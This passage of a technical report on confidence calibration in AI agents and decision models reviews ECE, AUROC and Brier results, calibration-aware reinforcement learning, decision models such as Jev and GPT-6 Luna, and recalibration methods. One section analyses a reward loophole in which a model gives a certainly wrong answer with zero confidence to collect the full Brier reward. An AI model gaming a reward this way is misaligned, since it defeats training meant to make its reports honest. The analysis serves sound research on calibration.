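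| Test | Model | Released | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.51 | −3.5 |
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.36 | −0.45 |
| GAIA | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.22 | about 0 |
| GAIA | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
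| GAIA | Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.21 |
| τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.62 | −2.8 |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The ECE fell a lot between the oldest and the newest models, mainly because accuracy rose close to the level of confidence the oldest model already had. An agent's mean confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the agent is overconfident in every bin. Rabanser and colleagues report severe overconfidence for all agents on τ-bench, so the sum should be close to the true mean there. It is 0.88 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.88 for GPT-5.2 and 0.91 for GPT-5.5. The confidence of these agents therefore hardly changed over two years, while their accuracy rose from 20.5% to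 79.5%.

In the most extreme case, Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy and ECE on GAIA add up to 1.00, which suggests that it gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 100. If an agent always did this, its ECE would equal its error rate, so its calibration score would rise whenever its accuracy did, even if it couldn't recognize any of its failures. A gate that relied on this agent's confidence would let through almost every answer, including most of the 21% that are wrong.

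The pattern holds across all 15 agents in the GAIA table. Accuracy has a correlation of about 0.77 with the calibration score and about −0.3 with AUROC. With so few agents, the negative correlation could be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that more capable agents are better at spotting their own failures.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that post-training has become better at reducing overconfidence, which may be true of some models. The agent at the top of the GAIA table is right 68.5% of the time with an ECE of 0.03, so its mean confidence must be near 70%. Its confidence is also informative, with an AUROC of 0.80 and a skill score of 0.26. However, only this agent and GPT-5.5 clearly beat a constant prediction equal to their own success rate on GAIA. For most of the others, a developer who wants to treat the agent's confidence as a probability would do better to use its average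 success rate instead.

The predictability score alone doesn't show how well an agent can tell its successes from its failures. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both score 0.80 on GAIA, but GPT-5.5 reached that score by distinguishing some of its successes from its failures, while Gemini 3.5 Flash reached it by rarely failing.

The evidence on discrimination is less clear than the evidence on calibration because τ-bench is so small. The study describes five runs per task, or 130 in total, but the dashboard's accuracies fit 78 runs, or three per task. (GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 out of 78, and no whole number out of 130 gives that percentage.) GPT-5.5 therefore failed only 16 times. By a standard approximation, its true AUROC is between 0.59 and 0.85, and GPT-5.2's is between 0.44 and 0.70. These ranges overlap, and they should be even wider because the approximation treats repeated runs of a task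 as independent. The apparent improvement from GPT-5.2's 0.57 to GPT-5.5's 0.72 could be chance.

Rabanser and colleagues find that most agents' risk-coverage curves on τ-bench look like those of a random ordering, and that only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 do modestly better. The dashboard's averages are consistent with this. The 15 agents' mean AUROC is 0.72 on GAIA, and the figures for both benchmarks together imply a mean of about 0.55 on τ-bench. These results fit poorly with the study's suggestion that success is easier to predict on τ-bench because the agent has fewer possible actions and hears back from the customer.

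The evidence for a decline on GAIA is stronger, at least for Google's small models. AUROC fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a drop too large to attribute to chance even if each of the 165 questions counts only once. The drop from 0.80 for GPT-5.2 to 0.76 for GPT-5.5 is too small to interpret.

A model's AUROC can fall even if it judges its own answers as well as before. A weak agent fails many tasks in obvious ways, for instance because a tool returned an error and it never found an answer. A stronger agent solves those tasks, so its remaining failures are mostly plausible wrong answers, which are harder to recognize. Comparing the two models' confidence only on questions where both gave a complete answer would help distinguish this effect from worse self-judgment. Under either explanation, the newer model's confidence is of little use to the owner of a gate,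 even after recalibration. The older model's confidence was far too high, but it ranked answers well enough for recalibration to make it useful.

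## How do language models produce these numbers, and what do the numbers track?

Rabanser and colleagues got their confidence ratings by asking each agent for a number. A developer can also read the probabilities the model computes for its own words, compare several of the model's answers to the same question, or train an extra component to predict whether the model is right. These methods differ in the resources they need, and they can give very different numbers for the same answer.

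### Four sources

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the model must answer a refund request with one word, and it gives "pay" a probability of 0.60, "refuse" 0.15 and all other tokens together 0.25. The program that calls the model can ignore the other tokens and rescale these two probabilities to add up to 1, which gives 0.80 for paying and 0.20 for refusing.

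Token probabilities require almost no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway, but they are available only if the provider reveals them. The OpenAI and DeepSeek services that Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) tested in *Certain but not Probable?* revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Token probabilities suit short answers from a fixed list. In free text, the probability of one answer is split among several wordings, such as "Paris" and "the French capital". Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model that reasons at length before answering typically commits to an answer while reasoning, which inflates the probability of the answer it then writes down.

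Verbalized confidence, a probability that the model writes out when asked, works with any model and takes a few extra tokens. The model writes "90" because "90" is a likely continuation, and the number need not match the token probabilities of the answer. It also depends on the wording of the request. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, used equivalent prompts to ask models for their confidence in the same fixed answers. The scores changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, enough to flip the decision of a gate with a threshold of 0.8 in 4% to 9% of cases.

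To measure agreement, the program asks the model the same question several times, with tokens drawn at random according to their probabilities, and counts how often the same answer comes back. Ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one, and the program has to recognize when differently worded answers mean the same thing. Ten samples also allow only eleven possible scores, so a gate with a threshold of 0.95 accepts only unanimous answers. Unanimous answers can still be wrong. Meyer and colleagues found that all three extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another model's eight.

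The remaining source is a component trained on answers already marked right or wrong. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's hidden state. It takes little compute but requires access to the model's internals. A larger component can be a second language model that reads the question and answer, but running it takes additional compute.

Damani and colleagues compared three of these sources on a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained the model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

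| Source | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second model, trained as a classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The model got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, and its verbalized confidence had an ECE of 37%, so it must have stated nearly 100% almost every time. The token probabilities were almost as badly calibrated but ranked the answers best, so a developer with labelled cases could have made good use of them. The trained components were well calibrated on questions like those they had learned from, but much less so on the other tests.

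### The probability of a word and the probability of an event

A token probability is the probability that the model writes a certain token next. Toney-Wails and Wails show how much this can differ from the probability of an event in the world. They gave two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, ten tasks with known odds, such as flipping a coin, and told them to respond only with the result. Each model answered each prompt five times. The table shows the average probability of the answer's tokens when the prompt specified a fair coin, a fair die or a random card.

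| Task | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat | True probability of each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| Roll a die | 0.924 | 0.593 | 0.167 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.13 | 0.994 | 0.019 |

Both models always answered "heads" for the coin and 4 for the die. Adding the word "fair" raised DeepSeek's probability for its die answer from 0.3 to 0.593. When asked to explain the tasks, however, both models could describe the correct odds. A program could therefore get 0.999 from the probability of the token "heads" and 0.5 by asking the same model for the chance of heads. The 0.999 is a reasonable description of what the model will write, but it doesn't measure the coin's odds.

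At a refund gate, the probability of the word "pay" is the probability that the model will propose to pay. It may also be close to the probability that paying is right, because of how language models are first trained. They learn to predict the next token in a large collection of text, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, so its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If correct answers usually follow questions in the text, the probability of an answer token should roughly match how often that answer is correct.

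Later training can break this link. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, explain that training on human feedback encourages a model to concentrate probability on the answers people prefer, instead of matching the relative frequency of possible answers. When they tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this training generally worsened the calibration of its token probabilities. A developer using a token probability in a gate should therefore ask the model directly about the event, with a question such as "Is this decision correct, yes or no?", and check the probability of "yes" against outcomes.

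### Is it better to ask?

Tian and colleagues found that asking a model to state its confidence could give better-calibrated numbers than using the model's own probability for its answer. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2 on trivia, school science and questions that invite common misconceptions. On the trivia questions, asking for a confidence lowered calibration error from 0.140 to 0.068 for ChatGPT and from 0.078 to 0.024 for GPT-4. Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, often improved calibration further. On the science questions, asking ChatGPT for four guesses instead of one lowered its error from 0.234 to 0.065.

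Tian and colleagues compared verbalized confidence with agreement among sampled answers, though people often cite the result as showing that verbalized confidence beats token probabilities. Most providers did not reveal token probabilities in 2023, so the researchers estimated them by sampling ten answers and counting the most common one. The advantage of verbalized confidence was mostly in calibration. After they fitted a simple correction to both signals on the trivia questions, the Brier scores were similar, at 0.142 with sampling and 0.138 with verbalized confidence for ChatGPT, and 0.077 and 0.084 for GPT-4. On the misconception questions, however, GPT-4's corrected score improved from 0.362 with sampling to 0.227 with verbalized confidence.

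Later comparisons differ on whether verbalized confidence or agreement among repeated answers is more informative. On 100 trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the verbalized confidence of two models, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among three samples. These figures are uncertain because the models made only nine and eight errors, and three samples are very few for measuring agreement. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, described earlier, found agreement more informative.

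Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, read token probabilities from four models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. These probabilities had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the models' stated numerical confidence. On one of the tests, Gemma 4 stated a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers. For models that reason before answering, however, stated confidence did better than token probabilities in four of seven comparisons. This fits the observation by Damani and colleagues that the uncertainty has often disappeared by the time such a model writes its answer.

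Verbalized confidence can also fail in newer models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on identifying a teenager's writing. Claude Fable 5's confidence averaged 67.7 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 7.0 and a correlation with correctness of 0.12. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88.0, with a standard deviation of 5.2. The correlation was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o. Stated confidence better indicated which model had produced an answer than whether the answer was correct. The task is unusual, and the texts may have offered little basis for confidence, but a well-calibrated model would then have stated a confidence close to its low success rate.

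### Consistency instead of accuracy

If a model's untrained confidence is poor, researchers can train it to predict its own accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* with ten small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning. The researchers defined accuracy on each question as the probability the model gave to the correct option. They then trained a copy of the model, together with a linear probe, to predict this accuracy before the model answered. They kept whole topics out of the training data to test whether the skill transferred to them.

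Before training, the models' verbalized confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the unseen topics. Afterwards the probe's correlation was 0.73. This looks like a great success, but Yax and colleagues also checked whether the predictions followed something else, which they call output consistency:

```
consistency = 1 − entropy of the option probabilities / log(number of options)
```

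Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread across the options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is about 0.88 whichever option it favours. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

On medical questions from unseen topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The likely reason is that the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas medical topics such as ophthalmology were new. Predictions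 from models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when Yax and colleagues tested the models on science or medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the prediction tracked consistency rather than accuracy.

A model can give a false answer as consistently as a true one, and its internal state may then contain no sign of the error. On questions similar to its training data, it can learn which kinds it tends to get wrong. On other questions, the only available signal is how consistently it gives the same answer. That signal is informative where consistent answers are usually right, but a gate that relies on it will let through errors that the model repeats every time. Yax and colleagues tested only small models without reasoning, so it is uncertain whether larger models that check their work have the same limitation.

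### Commitment instead of correctness

Kumaran tested whether verbalized confidence instead reflects a model's readiness to stand by an answer. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told what would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know." One can then measure how well the rating predicts whether the answer was correct, and how well it predicts whether the model kept the answer.

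In the four models that did not reason, numerical confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.20. The difference was 0.13 for confidence expressed in words on a ten-step scale and 0.02 for token probabilities. Four reasoning models rated their confidence in words on four sets of questions, and the difference was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16.

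This difference alone doesn't prove much. If a model keeps its answer whenever its confidence is above some level, its confidence will predict that choice well even if it is just a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the worded confidence that could be predicted from the token probabilities and tested the remainder. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness only at about chance level (0.49). When Kumaran did the reverse and removed the worded confidence from the token probabilities, the remainder still predicted correctness (0.69).

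The test treats token probabilities as a stand-in for the model's evidence that an answer is right. That is plausible for multiple-choice answers without reasoning, but less so for reasoning models, whose token probabilities were often less informative than their stated confidence. However, Kumaran also found evidence inside a model by training linear probes on Gemma 4's hidden state just after it had answered and before it was told about the second phase. A probe for the later choice reached an AUROC of about 0.94 and one for correctness reached about 0.66, each at its best layer.

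A change in the confidence a gate uses may therefore reflect a change in how cautious the model is rather than how often it is right. A developer who switches models or rewrites the prompt should check the confidence against outcomes again, even if accuracy has stayed the same.

### What tools do to confidence

Tools let agents look things up and run calculations, which ought to give them a better basis for judging their answers. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that the effect depends on the tool. They tested a 3-billion-parameter model without tools, with a tool and a prompt explaining it, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. To compare the settings, they averaged the model's stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three.

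| Tool and test | No tool | Tool with a prompt | Tool with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Web search, HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code, AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less so. Xuan and colleagues explain that a search nearly always returns something, and the agent mistakes finding information for evidence that its answer is right. A program that fails returns an error message, a clear sign of trouble. The tools were tested on different kinds of questions, though, which may explain part of the difference.

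Confidence in wrong answers is also an incomplete measure of calibration. On Natural Questions, training with search raised the model's accuracy from 15.5% to 43.1%. A model that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy, would have become more confident in its wrong answers by the same amount while staying perfectly calibrated on average. If the model was about as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 0.72 without search and 0.52 with it, so its overall calibration improved. The same rough calculation shows the gap growing slightly on HotpotQA, from 0.67 to 0.69. On AIME 2024, the gap fell from 0.85 to 0.69 with training, but a prompt alone didn't help, because accuracy dropped from 12.2% to 4.4%. Confidence in wrong answers was above 0.85 in every setting, so a gate with a threshold of 0.8 would probably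 have accepted most of them.

### Rewarding good probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For questions with known answers, the score, or reward, is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reward does not depend on the model's confidence, so training does not discourage the model from being confident when it is wrong.

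One remedy is to add a reward based on a proper scoring rule, such as 1 minus the squared error used in the Brier score. Suppose the answer is right with probability t and the model states p. By the same algebra as for the Brier score:

```
expected reward  =  1 − t(1 − t) − (p − t)²
```

The stated probability p doesn't affect the first two terms, and the last is smallest when p = t, so the average reward is highest there. With t = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while stating 0.5 or 0.9 earns 0.75. A reward of 1 minus the absolute error doesn't have this property. With t = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.58 on average and stating 1 earns 0.70, so a model trained on this reward learns to exaggerate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that some recently proposed rewards are not proper scoring rules, so they don't guarantee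 calibrated confidence.

The Brier reward also encourages informativeness. Averaged over many cases, it equals 1 minus the Brier score, so by Murphy's split it rises with resolution and falls with miscalibration. Estimator A, which gave every refund request 0.90, would receive an average reward of 0.91. Estimator B, which separated the doubtful requests from the rest, would receive 0.9424. A reward of 1 minus the ECE would give both estimators the maximum of 1. A model trained on that reward could therefore settle on always giving the base rate, which is much easier to learn than telling right answers from wrong ones.

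A Brier reward alone has a loophole if the model also chooses the answer. It can give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a confidence of 0 and collect the full reward. Damani and colleagues therefore add the reward for correctness, in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards):

```
reward           =  correct − (p − correct)²        (correct is 1 or 0)
expected reward  =  t² − (p − t)²
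```

The best confidence is still p = t, which gives an average reward of t², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. If the logarithmic rule replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of −0.19 at its best confidence, while a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would get 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) contrasts RLCR with RLCD, the training method claimed for the decision model Jev, in which the scoring rule itself is the reward. RLCD need not create this incentive to choose wrong answers if the model only gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers and someone else has determined which one is correct.

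### What the training has achieved

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, RLCR lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy hardly changed, at 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning. On the six other tests, RLCR had an average ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and an AUROC of 0.68, so its improvement transferred better than the separately trained classifier's.

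Most of RLCR's improvement on HotpotQA came from learning the base rate. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a constant confidence of 0.62 would have scored about 0.235. RLCR's score was therefore only about a tenth lower than a constant's, while ordinary training left the confidence worse than a constant.

The reward can also damage accuracy. Xuan and colleagues tried several versions on search agents, with these results for the 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions:

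| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Correctness and full Brier penalty (RLCR) | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| Correctness and one third of the Brier penalty | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Separate rewards for right and wrong answers | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

RLCR looks best on both properties, but the agent now answers only half as many questions correctly. Across three models and three tests, accuracy fell in eight of nine cases. This may be because the expected reward is t², where t is the chance of a right answer, so attempting hard questions adds little reward. Raising t from 0 to 0.2 adds only 0.04, compared with 0.2 under the ordinary reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes such trade-offs between accuracy and calibration as common in methods that train both together.

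Xuan and colleagues' own reward, in the last row, always gives a right answer more than a wrong one, whatever confidence the agent states. It preserves accuracy, but the agent's Brier score is 0.303, worse than the 0.248 it would get by always stating its overall success rate. On a test with less familiar questions, the same agent scored 0.191, better than the 0.232 from always stating its success rate on that test.

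The confidence values a model tends to state before reinforcement learning can limit what it learns. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three models and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model produces. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards or away from a number is at most proportional to how often the model states it, so training has almost no effect on rarely used numbers. In a training run with RLCR, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not rise, because the model mostly shifted between a few values that it used often.

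Wang and colleagues' remedy is to first show the model examples with a wide range of confidence values. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target to the average of the question's success rate and that answer's result (1 if correct, 0 if not). They then select equally many examples for each target value. With this preparation, RLCR's average ECE on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086, and its AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. On general questions outside the training subject, the ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18, but the AUROC only rose from 0.69 to 0.71. The AUROC on mathematics was 0.72 before any training, so even RLCR without the preparation improved discrimination on the test questions, despite the flat curve during training. The preparation improved both measures for all five training methods they tried.

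Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used a Brier reward to train an agent that does household tasks in a text-based game. At each step, the agent states its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. Four versions of the reward lowered the ECE over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. But only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, and the average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Hathidara points out that much of the improvement is the agent learning the base rate. The trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054, and the worst of these is no better than the 0.054 that an agent would get by always stating 5.7%.

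Discrimination improved too, though less. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, while a control agent rewarded only for correct output format reached 0.71. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, to remove differences in difficulty, training brought no detectable improvement over the original agent. The trained agent had learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which of its attempts at a task were going wrong.

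## Do decision models work on a user's own data, and what can recalibration repair?

Since September 2026, several companies have sold decision models, which pick from a fixed list of answers and return probabilities, so a developer who needs probabilities for a gate no longer has to train a model. In outside tests, these probabilities matched the observed frequencies well on some data and badly on other data. A few dozen labelled cases are often enough to correct much of the mismatch, but the correction only helps if the model already tends to give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones.

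### What the makers promise

TypeSafe AI released Jev on 14 September 2026. A program sends Jev a text and one or more questions about it. There are three question types: Choice picks an option from a list and returns a probability for each option, Score rates the text on a rubric, and Noul returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether a statement is true. TypeSafe AI advises developers to ask about one specific thing at a time and combine the answers in code.

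In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026), the company's founder, promises "calibrated probabilities" with every answer and attributes the calibration to a training method called reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. The post explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", but that describes good ranking rather than calibration. Estimator D, which returned 0.60 for every right refund decision and 0.40 for every wrong one, fits the description but has an ECE of 0.40.

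It is also unclear whether the probabilities describe how likely an answer is to be correct or how likely a larger model is to give it. Islam (2026) points out in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* that TypeSafe used the predictions of the largest outside models as its reference, and that the launch post contains no calibration measurements. Probabilities that are calibrated against a larger model's answers may not be calibrated against the correct answers.

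Almeida also argues that a model that is right 95% of the time can't automate a task unless its output identifies the 5% of cases it gets wrong. This requires informative probabilities, because a model that returned 0.95 for every case would be calibrated but wouldn't identify its errors. The argument is a little too strong, since letting such a model handle every case is cheaper than reviewing them all if a mistake costs less than 20 times as much as a review. When mistakes cost more than that, the model has to identify its likely failures.

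OpenAI followed with its Decisions API, which entered beta on 6 October and became generally available on 22 October, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The API runs on GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive model, and its three question types closely resemble Jev's. The yes-or-no type, called a predicate, "estimates the probability that a condition is true", according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). That wording specifies what is estimated but not how well. Developers who use OpenAI's larger models may not be able to use token probabilities instead, since GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't provide them, according to the changelog.

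Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1 and Cloudflare's Clef also appeared that autumn, along with open-weight models such as Kev and Laya that copy Jev's interface.

### The same model on different data

In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), Messoudi, of the Université de Technologie de Compiègne, and Mansar, an independent researcher, tested several decision models on yes-or-no questions from six public datasets. Each test set has 250 to 1,050 cases. A prompt injection, in the third row, is text that tries to make a model ignore its instructions.

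| What the model has to detect | Jev: ECE | Jev: AUROC | GPT-6 Luna: ECE | GPT-6 Luna: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages (WildGuardMix) | 0.034 | 0.963 | 0.103 | 0.925 |
| Harmful messages (Aegis) | 0.183 | 0.936 | 0.297 | 0.864 |
| Prompt injections (S-Labs) | 0.185 | 0.947 | 0.262 | 0.888 |
| Unsafe agent runs (ATBench) | 0.076 | 0.768 | 0.230 | 0.842 |
| Relevant scientific papers (SciDocs) | 0.290 | 0.917 | 0.340 | 0.865 |
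| Relevant programming answers (StackOverflow) | 0.099 | 0.790 | 0.120 | 0.815 |

Jev's ECE is more than eight times as high on SciDocs as on WildGuardMix, and results differ greatly even between the two collections of harmful messages. This is what we would expect from Molas's argument about populations. Better calibration also doesn't reliably come with better ranking here. Jev is worst calibrated on SciDocs, but its probabilities rank the papers well, so recalibration could make them very useful. On ATBench, the dataset closest to a gate in an agent, Jev is fairly well calibrated but ranks much less well. GPT-6 Luna has a larger calibration error there but ranks the runs better, though with only 250 cases, that difference is somewhat uncertain.

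Rafe and Das, of Texas State University, sent identical requests to eight decision-model versions and four open language models. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, report these results for Jev:

| Task | Accuracy | ECE as delivered | ECE after a fitted correction | Largest share a gate could accept with at most 5% errors |
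|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business workflows, 2 to 5 options | 73% | 0.033 | 0.032 | 13% |
| Customer requests, 150 options | 91% | 0.032 | 0.032 | 93% |
| Four social-science tasks, 2 to 6 options | 50% to 66% | 0.251 | 0.038 | 0% |

The ECE is almost the same in the first two rows, but the gate could automate seven times as many decisions in the second. In the third row, a correction removes most of the calibration error. However, Jev's confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones on those tasks, so a firm that tolerates 5% errors would still have to review nearly everything.

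Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, had a higher ECE (0.061) on the first row's decisions, yet a gate using its token probabilities could accept 42% of them within the same error limit. The low share in the first row is therefore at most partly due to noise in the answer key, which came from a small language model that gives the same answer only 73.5% of the time when asked again.

### Overconfident on one task, too cautious on another

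Islam, a data engineer at the firm Verne, tested Jev on 1,232 messages from bank customers. Jev had to assign each message to one of 77 purposes, such as reporting a lost card. It gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and those were right 97.5% of the time. Answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time.

Overall, Jev's accuracy was 79.5% and its average confidence was 88.1%. This implies that answers with confidence below 1.0 had an average confidence of about 0.80 and were right about 67% of the time. Jev was therefore overconfident, but its confidence was still quite informative. Rafe and Das got similar results on 616 messages from the same public collection, with an accuracy of 82.1% and an ECE of 0.073.

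On police reports of car crashes, Jev made the opposite error. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, compared its answers with 2,416 judgments by people who had not seen those answers. Jev ranked the cases well but overstated how common the events were. According to figures Islam quotes from the study, its probabilities weren't extreme enough. For a rare event, it might return 0.10 when 0.03 would be right. Applying the correction for bank messages to crash reports would make the probabilities worse.

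Calibration can change even within one specialty. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Jev's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies on examination questions but too high on descriptions of patients. On those descriptions, Clef had the lowest ECE of the tested models, but its confidence rarely reached the threshold, so a gate would have sent almost everything to a doctor. These comparisons are rough because there were only 52 patients.

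Saha and Husain compared the default threshold of 0.50 with one tuned for each of six decision models. They gave the models 100 logs of an agent that handles apartment rentals and asked for the probability that each log contained an error, such as a failed booking.

The tuning aimed to balance precision, the share of flagged logs that really contain an error, with recall, the share of errors that the model flags. For an automatic alarm, Saha and Husain wanted at least 80% on both. Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1-ultra and OpenAI's service could reach this, and OpenAI's separated the two kinds of log best. Liquid's smaller d1 and Clef Flash gained more from tuning than the other three, but still fell short because their scores for good and bad logs overlapped too much, which a different threshold could not fix. With 100 logs, the order of the models could easily differ on another agent.

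### Changing the question

A correction fitted for one wording of a question may not hold for another. In Rafe and Das's benchmark, each option has a short name and a description of when it applies. When they attached the names "yes" and "no" to the opposite descriptions, Jev changed 50.5% of its answers on the workflow questions, compared with 1.3% when they repeated the same request. Its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.31, so it was mostly following the names. With digits or random letters as names, at most 2.8% of answers changed. Four of the larger open-weight decision models changed only 4% to 7% of their answers after the yes/no swap.

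The question type also matters. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) tested Jev on statements whose exact probability was known by construction, and found that Noul and Score answers matched those probabilities much better than Choice answers. Islam cites an informal test in which Jev had to choose the result of a fair die roll 400 times and chose 1 every time. Its average probability was 0.829, but it was right 19% of the time. This is another reason to ask a yes-or-no question about the one event that matters.

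Another problem arises when the right answer isn't on the list of options. Rafe and Das included 200 requests that fitted none of the 150 options. With a threshold that kept errors on ordinary requests near 5%, the gate accepted 31% of these 200 requests. After they added an "out of scope" option and chose the threshold again, it accepted 19.5%. Recalibrating on ordinary requests can't reveal this problem, because their right answers are always on the list.

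### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration uses labelled cases to work out how a model's probabilities should change. The developer fits a correction on some of the cases and checks it on the rest. Two of the three common methods work with log odds, which are 0 for a probability of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it:

```
z = ln(p / (1 − p))

temperature scaling:   new z = z / T
Platt scaling:         new z = a × z + b
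isotonic regression:   new p = event frequency among cases with similar scores,
                       where a higher score never gets a lower new p
```

A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, which helps with overconfidence, and a temperature below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by a factor a and can also shift them all by the same amount b. The earlier correction for a new base rate is Platt scaling with a = 1. Isotonic regression assumes only that the frequency doesn't fall as the score rises. It can fit curves that the other two methods can't, but it needs more labelled cases.

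Estimator F gives a simple example. It returned 0.90 for 800 refund decisions, of which 99% were right, and 0.50 for another 200, of which 54% were right. The log odds of F's two numbers are 2.197 and 0, and those of the true frequencies are 4.595 and 0.160. Platt scaling needs a and b such that:

```
a × 2.197 + b = 4.595
a × 0     + b = 0.160

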